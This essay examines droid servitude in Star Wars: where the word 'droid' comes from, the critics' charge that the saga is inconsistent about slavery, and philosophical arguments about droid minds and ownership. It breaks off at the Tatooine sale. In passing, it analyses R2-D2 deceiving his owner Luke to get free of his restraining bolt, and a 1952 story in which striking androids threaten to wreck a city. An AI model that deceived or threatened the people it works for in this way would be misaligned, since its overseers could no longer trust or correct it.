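# Droid servitude in Star Wars and the comedy of machine liberation

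## Droids, their owners and the charge against the saga

Droids are the robots of *Star Wars*, the space-adventure film series that the American director George Lucas began in 1977 and that his company, Lucasfilm, later extended into television, novels, comics and games. They repair starships, translate, treat the wounded, carry loads and fight wars. Most have owners. People in the films, including the heroes, buy and sell droids, fit them with devices that limit their movement, and erase their memories. Many of these droids joke, panic, sulk and grieve. Since at least 2008, writers have asked how a saga about freedom can treat droid servitude so casually.

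Three droids matter most to the dispute. R2-D2 is an astromech, a squat repair and navigation droid who speaks in beeps and has served several members of the saga's central family. C-3PO is a protocol droid, a fretful, human-shaped translator and etiquette expert. Anakin Skywalker, who later becomes the villain Darth Vader, built him as a boy. L3-37 is a pilot droid who built herself from spare parts and campaigns for droid rights, meaning an end to the ownership and forced obedience of droids.

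### The word

"Droid" is short for "android", and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines it as a robot, especially a humanoid one. In the films, the word is used more loosely for any robot, including the barrel-shaped R2-D2. The dictionary's contributors found it in an electronic copy of Lucas's second draft of the script, from January 1975, and its editors still want someone to check a paper copy. Lucasfilm has held "droid" as a trademark since 1977.

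Lucas was not the first to use the word "droid". The dictionary's earliest example comes from a July 1952 magazine story by Mari Wolf, a technician in the American rocket industry. Nobody has established whether Lucas knew the story, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Wolf, Mari*.

The word "droid" has an odd ancestor in Wolf's *Robots of the World! Arise!* (1952), a comedy about machine liberation that contains the first known "Droids". The owner narrates the story, in which three hundred androids walk out of a uranium plant. Their leader, Jerry, tells him that Americans will never be slaves and that the androids are free because they are "genuine Made-in-Americans". When the owner thinks of erasing their memory paths, Jerry, a telepath, hears the thought and threatens to wreck the city. The strike collapses within a day because androids built for work have no idea what to do without it. The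 owner helps by sitting up all night picturing how empty their free lives would be, knowing that the telepaths will absorb the idea. The androids return to their jobs with the title of men, and the story ends with Jerry asking where androids register to vote.

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour, and the Wordorigins entry *robot / android* (2025) traces its root to a word for slave. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek gave "robot" its modern sense in *R.U.R.* (1921), decades before *Star Wars*. In the play, a Humanity League protests against the exploitation of robots before the robots rise against their makers. Jamie Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, quotes the literary scholar Seo-Young Chu's remark that the notion of robot rights is as old as the word itself.

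### Films, series and canon

The nine main films came out as three trilogies, starting with the middle of the story. The table lists the relevant works in story order, with their release dates and how each one bears on droids.

| Work | Released | Bearing on droids |
|---|---|---|
| *The Phantom Menace* | 1999 | Anakin, an enslaved boy, has built C-3PO |
| *Attack of the Clones* | 2002 | A factory turns out an army of battle droids |
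| *The Clone Wars* (animated series) | 2008–2020 | Battle droids acquire personalities and comment on their fate |
| *Revenge of the Sith* | 2005 | A senator on the heroes' side orders the erasure of C-3PO's memory |
| *Solo* | 2018 | L3-37 starts a droid revolt |
| *Andor* (series) | 2022–2025 | An anxious family droid, B2EMO, mourns his owner |
| *Rogue One* | 2016 | K-2SO, an enemy droid whom a rebel has reprogrammed, fights for the rebels |
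| *Star Wars* (later subtitled *A New Hope*) | 1977 | Scavengers capture R2-D2 and C-3PO and sell them to the uncle of the hero, Luke Skywalker |
| *The Empire Strikes Back* | 1980 | Darth Vader recruits two droids among his bounty hunters |
| *Return of the Jedi* | 1983 | Luke presents both droids to a gangster as a gift |
| *The Mandalorian* (series) | from 2019 | The hero distrusts droids and has to work with them |
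| *The Force Awakens*, *The Last Jedi*, *The Rise of Skywalker* | 2015, 2017, 2019 | BB-8 joins the older droids; C-3PO loses and regains his memories |

Novels, comics and games add much more about droids, some of it contradictory, so it matters which of them are canon (the official continuing story). Lucasfilm announced what counted on 25 April 2014, according to *Biggest Star Wars Moments of 2014* on its website. The announcement, *The Legendary Star Wars Expanded Universe Turns a New Page*, listed the six films then in existence and *The Clone Wars* as canon, and promised that all new stories would connect with them. The older books, comics and games, previously called the "Expanded Universe", stayed in print as Legends. A companion notice, *Disney Publishing Worldwide and Random House Announce Relaunch of Star Wars*, attributed the discrepancies to separate teams having developed the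 stories for print and for the screen.

Critics of the saga have relied on different sources. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Are Droids Slaves?* (2015), the conservative columnist Jonathan Last considered only the films, because he thought later writers could overrule everything else. Kate Gardner, in The Mary Sue's *The Way the Solo Novel Treats Female Droid L3-37 Is Horrifying*, argued largely from a passage in the novelisation of *Solo*. The novel spells out some things that the film leaves open, so someone who knows only the film could fairly reject part of Gardner's case. The films are safer evidence because nearly all of the audience has seen them.

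### The inconsistency argument

Together, the complaints form an argument with five premises, but three terms need defining first. *Organic* is the saga's word for a biological being, human or alien. *Sentience* is the capacity to feel, for instance pain or fear, although characters in the films often use the word to mean self-awareness. A *person* is a being whose mind and moral standing make it wrong to treat it as a mere thing.

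1. Many droids feel and choose, and so are persons.
2. Organics own these droids and control them.
3. Owning a person is slavery, and it is wrong however kind the owner.
4. The saga condemns the enslavement of organics and praises freedom.
5. The saga shows its heroes owning droids without treating this as a wrong.

Therefore the saga is inconsistent about what it asks its audience to condemn.

The first two premises describe the fictional world, and the third is a moral claim that most viewers would grant at once if the property were human. The last two concern storytelling. Saying that a saga "condemns" something is shorthand for how it frames that thing through music, consequences, who gets the audience's sympathy and who has the last word. Many good films have heroes who fail to see a wrong, so Luke's failure to notice the position of his droids is not in itself a fault in the film. If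 the film is at fault, it is because nothing in its framing shows that he is missing something.

The argument does not need every droid to be a person, but the droids with minds must also be the ones with owners. The Washington Free Beacon essay sets aside the little wheeled machines in the corridors of the Death Star, the enemy's battle station, as plain robots. R2-D2 and C-3PO meet the condition because the films give them the most personality and also put them up for sale.

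The phrase "however kind the owner" matters in the third premise because Luke is good to R2-D2. Without it, a defender could answer the whole charge by pointing to their friendship.

The fourth premise looks the easiest, and it has support on screen. In *Solo*, the Wookiee Chewbacca abandons a robbery to fight for enslaved members of his own species. *Droid rights*, an article in the fan encyclopedia Wookieepedia, reports that the saga's Galactic Constitution outlaws slavery and that campaigners for droids appeal to it. But the heroes' record on organics is also patchy. *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things That Star Wars Slides Right By* (2013) complains that the Jedi, the saga's order of warrior monks, took the boy Anakin away from slavery and never went back for his mother. Last makes the same complaint, which is fair but damages the premise less than it might seem to. Anakin's separation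 from his mother feeds the rage that turns him into Darth Vader, so leaving her there has terrible consequences in the story, while leaving a droid in service has none comparable.

Lucasfilm's website has a small example of the fifth premise. Its profile *L3-37* calls the droids at the crime syndicate's mine on the planet Kessel "enslaved". Its profile *R2-D2* recounts how scavengers captured him and sold him to a farmer, and it describes his service, his bravery and his successive "masters", but it never calls him a slave. This is weak evidence, since the profiles are promotional copy and perhaps by different writers, but they do use different language for villains' droids and heroes' droids.

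The argument leaves open how to resolve the inconsistency. One way is to keep the heroes blameless and deny that droids have minds. A fan critic does this in Twenty Sided's *Knights of the Old Republic EP20*, supposing that droids have no real feelings and only display them for their owners' convenience, so a protocol droid that seems worried is signalling that it may soon fail at its task. He admits that he made this explanation up. It restores consistency, but viewers would have to treat the fears and affections that make them fond of C-3PO as mere status signals. The other way is to accept that droids have minds and change the stories so that owning droids counts against the heroes.

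### Who has made the charge

The charge has come from people with little else in common. *The Plight of Star Wars’ Droids* (2013), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, mentions a 2008 podcast in which the science-fiction novelist Robert J. Sawyer made a similar argument. The post was prompted by a *Slate* essay in which Erik Sofge wrote that "George Lucas doesn't care about metal people". Sofge argued that a children's saga with as many friendly aliens as wicked ones gives its robots fear and misery, then uses their suffering as entertainment. The blogger added that neither Lucas nor his heroes nor most of the audience seemed bothered, and admitted to having given it little thought before reading Sofge. This admission is some evidence for the fifth premise, since the films had never prompted an attentive viewer to object.

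Fans also discussed Sofge's essay. On the technology forum Slashdot, one commenter argued that R2-D2 and C-3PO had been around so long that erasing their memories would be just like erasing a human's.

The conservative version of the charge appeared with *The Force Awakens*. Last wrote his essay half as a joke, the latest in a line of pieces claiming that the tyrannical Empire is the better side. He argued that the rebels depend on unpaid droid labour, while the Empire hires droid bounty hunters and intends to pay them. Jonah Goldberg followed two weeks later with Townhall's *'Star Wars' and Slavery* (2016), which opens with the question of whether an opponent of slavery may still like the films. Goldberg rejected the claim that the Empire are the good guys, but he found Last's case about droids "nearly incontrovertible" (as reprinted in The Patriot Post, 2016) and said the new film had not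 changed his mind.

Until 2018, critics had objected mainly that the *Star Wars* films did not address droid servitude. In *Solo*, a droid, L3-37, objects to it herself. Some gave the film credit for this, as the title of The Washington Post's *‘Solo’ gets one thing right* (2018) indicates. But L3-37 loses her body and ends up inside a ship's computer. According to Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Let’s Talk About SOLO’s Darkest, Most Disturbing Twist* (2018), her fate highlights "one of the saga's most inconsistent positions on the rights of sentient beings", which is nearly the same conclusion as that of the argument above.

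Feminist critics objected to the comedy in *Solo*. Gardner in The Mary Sue, /Film's *The Women Of 'Solo* and the Los Angeles Review of Books' *L3-37 and the Droid Rights Charade* all criticize how the film handles L3-37's activism, and the last connects the laughs directly to her being female. Their accusation is in one respect more serious, because the makers of the 1977 film may have overlooked the position of droids, while the writers of *Solo* must have thought about droid rights to joke about them.

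The charge has persisted. The central question of Pop Culture Detective's 2020 video essay, *The Tragedy of Droids in Star Wars*, was whether droids are clever tools, mechanical pets or beings with feelings and free will. In 2026, Looper's *Star Wars Needs To Address Its Biggest Droid Problem* still called for a proper story about droid liberation.

The writers on this list did not all make the observation independently, since Goldberg got the idea from Last and the law blogger got it from Sofge. The list still shows that people of very different politics tend to find the point hard to dismiss once someone has raised it.

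### *Star Wars* in the scholarship on robot rights

Academics who write about the moral standing of machines have paid much less attention to the saga. Harris, a researcher at the Sentience Institute, took 294 publications from an earlier systematic review and searched the 270 with available full texts for the names of well-known works and authors. "Star Wars" appeared in 16 (5.9%), while "Asimov", for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, appeared in 71 (26.3%). "Star Trek" appeared in 23, *R.U.R.* in 19 and *Terminator* in 18.

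The coverage is good, and the 24 missing texts could not close the gap. Even if all of them mentioned *Star Wars* and none mentioned Asimov, the saga would reach only 40. The weak point is the keyword. Harris did not check the hits by hand, so a passing joke counts the same as a chapter, and a paper on military robots might register because "Star Wars" was also the nickname of an American missile-defence programme. The search could also miss relevant texts, since an author could discuss C-3PO at length without naming the franchise. The comparison with Asimov is not quite like for like either. His surname appears wherever anyone cites his stories or his Three Laws of Robotics, a fictional code of conduct for machines, and scholars have reasons to bring up the laws that have nothing to do with robot rights.

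The count supports only the claim that scholars in this field seldom refer to *Star Wars*. It can't measure how the films have shaped the intuitions of people who grew up with them, including scholars, and it leaves out anything published after the review. Harris adds that scholars in this field usually use *Star Wars* as a popular reference point for artificial beings, while *R.U.R.* and the Swedish television series *Real Humans* explicitly address the moral standing of such beings. That description fits the 1977 film better than *Solo*, in which Lando Calrissian, L3-37's captain, asks whether she needs anything and she answers, "Equal rights?"

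## Do droids have minds? What the films show

The inconsistency argument starts from the premise that many droids feel and choose, and so are persons. Feeling, choosing and being a person are different things, but critics of the saga often conflate them.

### Feeling, thinking, choosing and being a person

Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and act sensibly in unforeseen situations. A chess computer has a narrow kind of intelligence and, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. Feeling, or sentience, can exist with very little intelligence, as it probably does in a mouse.

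Free will is harder to define. In *Are Androids Free?*, an undergraduate thesis that takes L3-37 as one of its cases, Salerno (2021) describes it as the ability to make unrestrained choices that come from the chooser. He defends compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if prior causes determine it. On this view, a droid's programming no more rules out free will than a person's upbringing does.

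Personhood is a moral notion as well as a psychological one. Steve Petersen, a philosopher who writes about robot servants, follows a tradition going back to John Locke that distinguishes "human", a biological category, from "person", a philosophical one. Chewbacca and the alien in *E.T.* are both persons in this sense. Philosophers disagree about which capacities entitle a being to moral consideration. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* lists the main candidates: reason on a broadly Kantian view, the capacity for pain and pleasure on a broadly utilitarian one, and a mixture of these or certain social relationships on other views. A droid who suffers but can barely reason would deserve moral consideration on the utilitarian view, but perhaps not on the Kantian one.

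### What counts as evidence in a story

Engineers could take a real robot apart to find out why it screams, but C-3PO, played by Anthony Daniels in a costume, has no inner workings beyond those the films give him. The evidence about whether he has a mind is therefore what the films depict and how they frame it.

Audiences also judge the minds of organic characters by outward evidence. They never see a scan of Chewbacca's brain, and the films don't subtitle his roars. Audiences credit him with a mind because of how he acts, how his friends answer him and how the films present his distress as serious. The films give the same kinds of evidence for R2-D2. Anyone who accepts that Chewbacca has a mind but denies that R2-D2 does needs a reason from within the story, and it isn't obvious that being made of metal is a good one.

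Viewers' affection for droids is weaker evidence of droid minds than it seems, because people can feel for a machine without good grounds. In their post *Is C-3PO Alive?*, the philosophers Swanson and Schwitzgebel (2018) argue that viewers who squirm when a droid is in danger tacitly assume that droids have lives that can go better or worse. One reader commented that people simply enjoy the droids as characters. The post also mentions experiments by the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who found people reluctant to smash cute robots that she does not consider alive.

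Many scenes in the films make no sense unless the droid in them wants or fears something. Cavelos (1999), in *R2-D2 and C-3PO*, gives specific examples of droids' mental states. R2-D2 is excited when he discovers that Princess Leia is a prisoner on the Death Star. On the swamp planet Dagobah, he falls into the water and whistles casually to cover his embarrassment, which would be odd if he felt none.

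### Jonathan Last's argument, step by step

Jonathan Last made the best-known case for droid minds in his Washington Free Beacon essay. He bases it on a handful of moments in the 1977 film, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

Last begins by arguing that C-3PO would easily pass the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. C-3PO surely would, but the test measures intelligent behaviour and gives little evidence of feeling. Passing it has also become less impressive since 2015. Nautilus' *The Intelligent Life of Droids* points out that language models already produce text that readers often cannot tell from human writing.

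Luke says of R2-D2 that he has never seen such devotion in a droid. Last argues that devotion implies free will, because a devoted being chooses loyalty over abandonment. This inference is too quick, since dogs can be devoted and few people would base a theory of free will on them. Luke also misreads R2-D2's behavior, thinking the droid is searching for a former owner when it is trying to deliver Leia's message. His remark undermines Last's separate claim that R2-D2 and C-3PO are average droids who can represent all the others, because Luke grew up on a farm that used droids and says he has never seen one so devoted.

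Last's third piece of evidence is fear. After R2-D2 runs away, Luke finds C-3PO hiding, and C-3PO begs Luke not to deactivate him. Last infers that droids have emotions and understand their own mortality. The emotion is hard to deny, especially as C-3PO hid before there was anyone to impress. It is less certain that he understands death. A little later, in Ben Kenobi's house, he asks whether he may shut himself down for a while. Being switched off doesn't frighten him in itself, so he must dread either a permanent end or a punishment, and the film doesn't show which. A later scene would have supported Last's claim better. When R2-D2 comes back from the final battle badly damaged, C-3PO offers his own circuits and gears for the repair, which suggests that he understands very well what losing his friend would mean.

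The weakest step is Last's claim that droids have an elementary theology, based on C-3PO exclaiming "Thank the Maker!" as he is lowered into an oil bath. The phrase need not express religious belief, any more than "thank goodness" does, and *The Phantom Menace* later gave C-3PO a literal maker, a small boy. In *Return of the Jedi*, C-3PO shows that he knows what a god is when he protests that impersonating one is against his programming, but that doesn't show that he believes in one. What he says right after "Thank the Maker" is much better evidence, because he describes how good the bath is going to feel, and a being that looks forward to a pleasure is sentient in the sense that the premise requires.

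Last concludes from this that C-3PO is conscious, sentient and a person. He supports the claim of sentience well, but he infers personhood from it without saying what a person is, and on most accounts many sentient animals are not persons.

### R2-D2's lies

Last could have made more of R2-D2's dishonesty. While cleaning R2-D2, Luke finds a fragment of Leia's recording. R2-D2 tells him the whole message might play if Luke removed the bolt that keeps the droid from leaving. When Luke removes it, the recording vanishes. R2-D2 acts as if he doesn't know what Luke is talking about, and leaves that night.

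To trick Luke, R2-D2 needs an aim of his own, an idea of what Luke wants, and a plan for making Luke believe something false. Nautilus treats these deceptions as evidence of a mind, and notes that children become capable of this kind of manipulation only at about three or four. Nobody told R2-D2 how to carry out his mission, and he carries it out against the wishes of the person who has just bought him. This counts against the objection that he is only obeying Leia, who gave him the mission earlier. The trick doesn't prove that droids feel pain or pleasure, but it is better evidence that a droid can choose than anything Luke says about devotion.

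### The torture room

The evidence about pain comes mostly from one short scene. In *Return of the Jedi*, the gangster Jabba the Hutt has a room under his palace where a droid overseer, EV-9D9, assigns new droids their jobs. Machinery tears one droid apart. Another droid presses hot metal against the feet of a power droid, a boxy machine that is more or less a walking battery, and the power droid squeals.

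In an extract from *Star Wars Psychology*, published as Civilian Reader's *Excerpt* (2015), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies takes the squeal as a hint that droids do feel pain. EV-9D9 tells R2-D2 that he will soon learn some respect, and Last argues that nobody would need to teach respect to a machine without a will, since its owner could program it in. In Speculative Faith's *Pretense or Reality*, a blogger who doubts that machines can be sentient at all also asks why anyone would need a torture chamber for droids that could be programmed to obey.

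One mundane answer is that the filmmakers wanted a dungeon and did not think about droid engineering. That answer weakens Last's inference about programming, but not the evidence about pain. The scene is there to show how cruel Jabba's household is, and it can do that only if the droids suffer. According to the critic Walter Chaw, who reviewed *Solo*, Roger Ebert considered it one of the wonders of the original trilogy that its droids think and feel, which makes their torture visceral.

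ScreenAnarchy's *Destroy All Monsters* (2015) goes on to ask whether droids aren't people, if they feel pain and have recognisable personalities. Some droids do have distinct personalities. R2-D2 is nothing like C-3PO, and neither resembles E-3PO, a rude protocol droid. But the droid who squeals is not one of these personalities. It has legs but is otherwise close to an appliance. The scene better supports the broad claim that even humble droids can suffer than the claim that they are persons.

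### Battle droids

Battle droids are the hardest case. In *The Phantom Menace*, their first appearance, the Trade Federation invades Naboo with an army of thin, identical droids controlled from a ship in orbit. When Anakin destroys the ship, the whole army shuts down.

The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) considers what it would take to build a real C-3PO. The robot would have to speak and act in line with its goals across a wide range of unexpected circumstances, and everything that enabled it to do so would have to be on board. Someone who follows detailed instructions over a telephone displays the intelligence of the person giving them. The battle droids in *The Phantom Menace* (1999) fail the on-board condition because a ship controls them, so by this standard most of the intelligence on the battlefield belongs to the ship.

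Later stories changed the droids, who grumble, ask foolish questions and panic in *Revenge of the Sith* and *The Clone Wars*. The heroes still cut them down by the hundred, often for laughs. In *Revenge of the Sith*, R2-D2 squirts oil at two heavier models and sets them alight, which the film treats as a gag. Another Nautilus article notes that battle droids cry out, and suggests that droids are foreign enough for audiences to accept the mass killing easily.

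The law blogger at The Volokh Conspiracy has a similar explanation. Elves get more sympathy than droids because they look more like us, and stories that argue for the rights of artificial beings usually make them look human, like the android Data in *Star Trek*. This explanation has some merit, but R2-D2 gets more sympathy than battle droids do, even though he is shaped like a barrel and they have heads, arms, legs and voices. Having a name and a friend seems to matter more than looking human. R2-D2 has both, while few battle droids survive long enough to get either.

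Killing droids is also practical for the filmmakers, because a family film can show machines being sliced in half without blood or grief. That excuse works only if the droids feel nothing, but much of the comedy depends on their sounding as if they do. The lack of grief doesn't show that battle droids are mindless, since the films present the deaths of stormtroopers, the Empire's armoured human soldiers, with just as little regret.

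### Are they persons?

Philosophers have asked whether droids are persons since at least 2005, when Robert Arp contributed *If Droids Could Think*, a chapter whose subtitle describes droids as slaves and persons, to the collection *Star Wars and Philosophy*. The main title echoes a joke in *Attack of the Clones*, where Obi-Wan Kenobi says that if droids could think, none of us would be here. This is the plainest denial of droid minds in the films, and it comes from one of their wisest characters. Obi-Wan assumes that thinking droids would already have got rid of their masters, so he takes their obedience as proof that they cannot think. This is a poor argument, because enslaved humans have obeyed too.

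The law professor F. Patrick Hubbard (2011) offers a more careful test. He asks what should happen if an artifact, such as a large computer system, requests that people treat it as a person and not as property. He would grant it a legal right to personhood if it had three capacities:

- to interact with its environment and to engage in complex thought and communication;
- to be aware of itself as a self and to care about how its own life goes, according to a plan that it has for it;
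- to live in a community with other persons on the basis of, at least, mutual self-interest.

R2-D2 plainly has the first capacity. His trick on Luke would be enough to show it, and C-3PO and several pilots understand his beeps. He also does well on community, since he keeps a friendship going for decades and people trust him with their lives. It is less clear whether he has a plan for his life. He is stubborn, has preferences, and pursues a mission through capture and sale, but the missions usually serve somebody else. A defender could say that many humans find their purpose in a cause or a family, while a sceptic could say that nobody ever gave him the chance to want anything else. On balance he passes, though less easily than L3-37, who has plans and states them openly.

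A battle droid from *The Phantom Menace* fails because too little of what it does comes from itself. A later battle droid is a borderline case. It talks, reacts to surprises and worries about its own survival, so it seems to have some sense of self, but it shows no plans beyond the next few minutes. Battle droids also bicker with one another, but the stories mostly show them at war, where they have little chance to display other signs of community.

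Hubbard's three capacities do not include the ability to feel pain. The squealing power droid would probably fail his test, but burning its feet would still be wrong. James Okapal's chapter *Of Battle Droids and Zillo Beasts* (2015) uses the saga to explain why such cases need more than one notion of moral status, and distinguishes moral considerability, relevance and significance. Roughly, a being is considerable if it counts at all, and its significance is how much it counts. A power droid or a battle droid could count, but less than a human.

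### The objection from programming

The most serious objection is that droids' behaviour on screen, even taken at face value, does not show that they feel anything. This extends the fan critic's idea that a droid's worries are status signals. The program would explain every sign of fear or gratitude, leaving nothing for an inner life to explain. Speculative Faith makes this argument in reply to Last, and accuses him of drawing large conclusions from small details. A religious version adds that if human sentience is a divine spark, nobody should expect to find it in something people built.

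Philosophers know a version of this from John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, uses a codebook to match incoming Chinese symbols with other symbols, and passes the results out. He seems to people outside to understand Chinese, though he understands none of it. Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding, however good the output. Dan Burkett tries to turn the experiment against Searle in a chapter that renames it the Bocce Room, after a language C-3PO speaks. He stresses that learning a language shapes the behaviour of humans and machines in similar ways, and concludes that people should not treat droids as second-class beings, according to the summary by Ceravolo, Cinti and Mortini (2016) in *The Ultimate Star Wars and Philosophy*. This shifts the burden of proof without quite answering Searle, who never denied that the behaviour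 could be alike.

Functionalism is a more direct reply to him. Salerno defines it as the theory that the role a state plays in a system determines which mental state it is, whatever the system is made of. On this view, if something in C-3PO responds to threats, makes him hide and plead, and fades when the danger has gone, it is fear. Many philosophers reject functionalism, and the films cannot settle whether it is true.

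A droid's emotions can also be real even if they were designed. A contributor to the gaming forum EN World, in *How would a droid pursue personhood?*, argues that R2-D2 never behaves outside the emotional range his designers intended, and only does what a military astromech on commando missions should do. That may well be right, but evolution also gave humans an emotional range that suited certain jobs, and nobody concludes from this that human fear is a pretence. Civilian Reader's extract makes a grimmer comparison, to the people who once cut open live animals and marvelled at how well the animals imitated pain.

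The 1977 film supplies the best answer. Early on, the two droids quarrel and separate in an empty desert, and R2-D2 rolls alone into a canyon at dusk, whimpering nervously before anyone has appeared. A droid could be built to display fear only to inform or please its owners, as the sceptic supposes, but such a droid would have no reason to whimper here, where only the scavengers hiding among the rocks can hear it. The film includes the whimper to let the audience know that R2-D2 is frightened.

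### The objection from inconsistency

Another objection is that the films are inconsistent about whether droids have minds. The power droid squeals at hot metal, but in *Attack of the Clones* C-3PO seems to feel no pain when a machine cuts off his head. Battle droids are puppets in one film and nervous individuals in the next. Someone on the EN World forum also sensibly asked why anyone would give a combat droid fear or ambition. If the depiction contradicts itself, perhaps there is no fact about whether droids have minds, and the premise is neither true nor false.

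This objection works fairly well against claims about droids in general. Looper's *Do The Droids In Star Wars Have Feelings?* reports that Travis Langley, a psychology professor, told a 2016 Comic-Con panel that droids would pass any objective criterion of sentience. He overreached, because there is no agreed criterion for them to pass, and he illustrated the claim with C-3PO, the easiest case. But the contradictions concern physical pain and battle droids, and a character can have an unreliable sense of pain and still have a mind. The films are very consistent about C-3PO's anxiety and R2-D2's obstinacy. Looper describes C-3PO in the prequels as elated when Anakin comes home and devastated when Anakin's wife dies.

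### If only some droids are persons

Chris Snellgrove, in *Are Star Wars Droids Sentient AI Or Not?*, thinks that most droids are not sentient. He cites a 2018 reference book, *Star Wars: The Complete Visual Dictionary*, which he says describes the vast majority as machines that carry out programmed tasks. He writes that to an ordinary citizen, a droid is like a fancy coffee maker. He considers R2-D2, C-3PO and K-2SO exceptions because they have gone long enough without a memory wipe. The films have more authority here than a reference book, and the squealing power droid is hard to reconcile with the book's claim, but the films do contain machines that give no sign of a mind.

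The inconsistency argument still holds, because it doesn't require every droid to be a person, but the kind of wrong changes. If all droids were persons, buying any droid would be slavery. If only some are, a buyer usually doesn't know whether the droid he is buying is a person, and in the films nobody tries to find out. Luke's uncle, for example, asks C-3PO which machines he can talk to, but not whether he would mind being sold.

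On Snellgrove's account, a droid that was an appliance when it was sold could also become a person later. Its owner would then become a slaveholder without having done anything. A cautious owner would watch for signs of a mind and change the arrangement when they appeared, but none of the films' heroes makes a habit of this.

Whether droids have minds also affects how we judge the saga's wars. Ceravolo and colleagues describe an essay by Charles Camosy on the destruction of the second Death Star. Camosy counts its workers as innocent because most were clones or droids who had no choice, though he admits that it is controversial whether droids are people. He still thinks the attack was justified. Battle droids raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If they are persons, the Jedi may still defend themselves, as they may against human conscripts, but the jokes about the droids' deaths become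 much harder to excuse.

### The Force and who counts as alive

*Star Wars* seems to have its own test, which is connection to the Force. Obi-Wan describes the Force, the power that the Jedi draw on, as an energy field created by all living things. *The Phantom Menace* added that midi-chlorians, microscopic organisms inside cells, connect living beings to it. Droids have no cells. According to The Direct, droids in stories in every medium have for decades lacked true sensitivity to the Force, although it can act on them as it acts on a rock. If droids are outside the field that all life creates, perhaps they are not alive. IG-11, a droid in *The Mandalorian*, says that he was never alive.

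The midi-chlorian rule has the same weakness as the lists of life's characteristics in biology textbooks. Swanson and Schwitzgebel go through those lists and find that they describe only life on Earth. Requiring common descent or particular organic molecules would exclude life that began on another planet. Requiring reproduction would exclude mules and sterile worker ants. Evolution happened to an organism's ancestors, and it is unclear why that should decide whether the organism is alive now. The hardest item is metabolism, the use of energy to maintain a body, but they suggest that even a narrow definition would include C-3PO if he can polish his head and order a replacement arm. They conclude that what matters is whether a system uses resources to accomplish its own functional aims, though they concede that this may include a robot vacuum cleaner.

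Being alive is the wrong test for personhood in any case. One reader of their post remarked that a corn plant is alive but does not have a life, while a friendly ghost in a story seems to have a life without being alive. By Obi-Wan's definition, corn contributes to the Force. Nobody thinks corn is a person, so contributing to the Force is not enough to make something a person, and the films give no reason to think it is necessary. Using the Force is an even worse test, because Han Solo is a person and cannot use it.

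A rival idea in the saga separates the spirit from the body. The Jedi master Yoda tells Luke that they are luminous beings, not crude matter. Reel World Theology's *Imago Droid* considers whether droids might be luminous beings too, and points out that some of the Eastern religions that influenced Lucas assign souls even to inanimate objects. If crude matter is not what counts, it is odd to exclude droids because of what they are made of.

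Most writers who wanted a droid to use the Force have kept the biological rule. The Direct lists several examples. Skippy, from a 1999 comic now in Legends, got his powers from midi-chlorians that had contaminated his lubricants. The Iron Knights, also in Legends, were droid bodies housing living beings called Shards, who supplied the connection to the Force. T0-B1, in the first season of the non-canon animated series *Star Wars: Visions*, carried the soul of a dead Jedi apprentice.

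*Star Wars Visions: Tsukumo*, a 2026 manga by Eiichi Shimizu and Tomohiro Shimoguchi, does not follow the rule. An Imperial scientist builds the droid JK-00P to hunt down surviving Jedi. One of its targets, Nagi Tsukumo, defeats it, senses potential in it and offers to make it his apprentice. After Tsukumo dies of his injuries, JK-00P pulls a lightsaber to itself with the Force, without a borrowed soul or contaminated oil, and fights off stormtroopers to protect its companions.

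The manga is not canon, so it cannot show that droids in the films have any link to the Force. It is also unclear whether JK-00P's power comes from its mind. The Direct credits its growing sentience and Tsukumo's teaching, but also the Japanese folklore of *tsukumogami*, in which everyday objects, including umbrellas, acquire spirits after long use. Tsukumo offers the apprenticeship before JK-00P has shown any sign of the Force.

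## Ownership, exclusion and the restraining bolt

Giving R2-D2 orders does not by itself wrong him, even if he is a person, since soldiers, employees and children take orders too. The inconsistency argument depends on the stronger claim that organics own droids as well as command them.

### Owning someone

To own a being is to have the power to sell it, give it away, use it and destroy it, regardless of what it wants. The League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 similarly defined slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers of ownership. A master who has the power to sell his servant owns him, even if he would never sell him.

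Other relationships involve obedience without ownership. *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)* (1979), the published script of the 1977 film, shows two in one dinner conversation. Luke's uncle, Owen Lars, says that this year's harvest will let him hire more hands, who would earn wages and could leave. Owen is also Luke's guardian, and he wants Luke to stay another season although Luke is desperate to go to the Academy. He is using his authority partly for his own benefit, which is a fault in a guardian, but he can't sell Luke, and his authority will end. Luke argues that the farm now has more than enough droids, and he hopes to get away by leaving the work to them, though they have no say in this.

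Military service comes closer to ownership, because a conscript cannot resign and his officers may send him to his death. But an army cannot sell a conscript, and his service normally ends. The clone troopers of the prequels are a harder case because a laboratory bred them to fight. In *The Plight of Droids*, a thread that a user called shaddai started on a role-playing forum, one player called the clones well-treated slaves, without pay, leave or property. Some of the player's evidence comes from novels now in Legends, but the films alone show that nobody asked the clones whether they wanted to serve.

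R2-D2 and C-3PO also serve in a war. A reader of a 2015 essay on the website GeekDad suggested that they chose to join the rebellion, but the 1977 film doesn't support this, at least for C-3PO. He protests at getting into the escape pod with R2-D2, and he later tells Luke that their last master was a Captain Antilles, so they had an owner on the rebel side too.

Keeping a pet is the closest of these relationships to owning a droid, because people do buy dogs and give them away. Another GeekDad reader thought that people in the films treat droids as we treat animals, and a comment on Alpaugh's *It's Our Lot in Life*, a Vassar College course essay, calls droids "metallic, highly intelligent space pets". The comparison describes the characters' attitudes fairly accurately, but it is a poor justification for owning droids. Buying a dog seems acceptable partly because a dog doesn't understand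 the sale and could not easily manage its own life, whereas C-3PO understands his sale well enough to join in the bargaining.

### The sale on Tatooine

The sale takes up only a few minutes of the 1977 film. Jawas, small hooded scavengers on the desert planet Tatooine, stun R2-D2 with a ray, weld a disk called a restraining bolt to his side and load him into their huge vehicle, the sandcrawler. C-3PO has already waved to the same vehicle, thinking it had come to save him. The two meet in a hold with about a dozen other droids, and when the sandcrawler stops, C-3PO asks whether the Jawas are going to melt them down.

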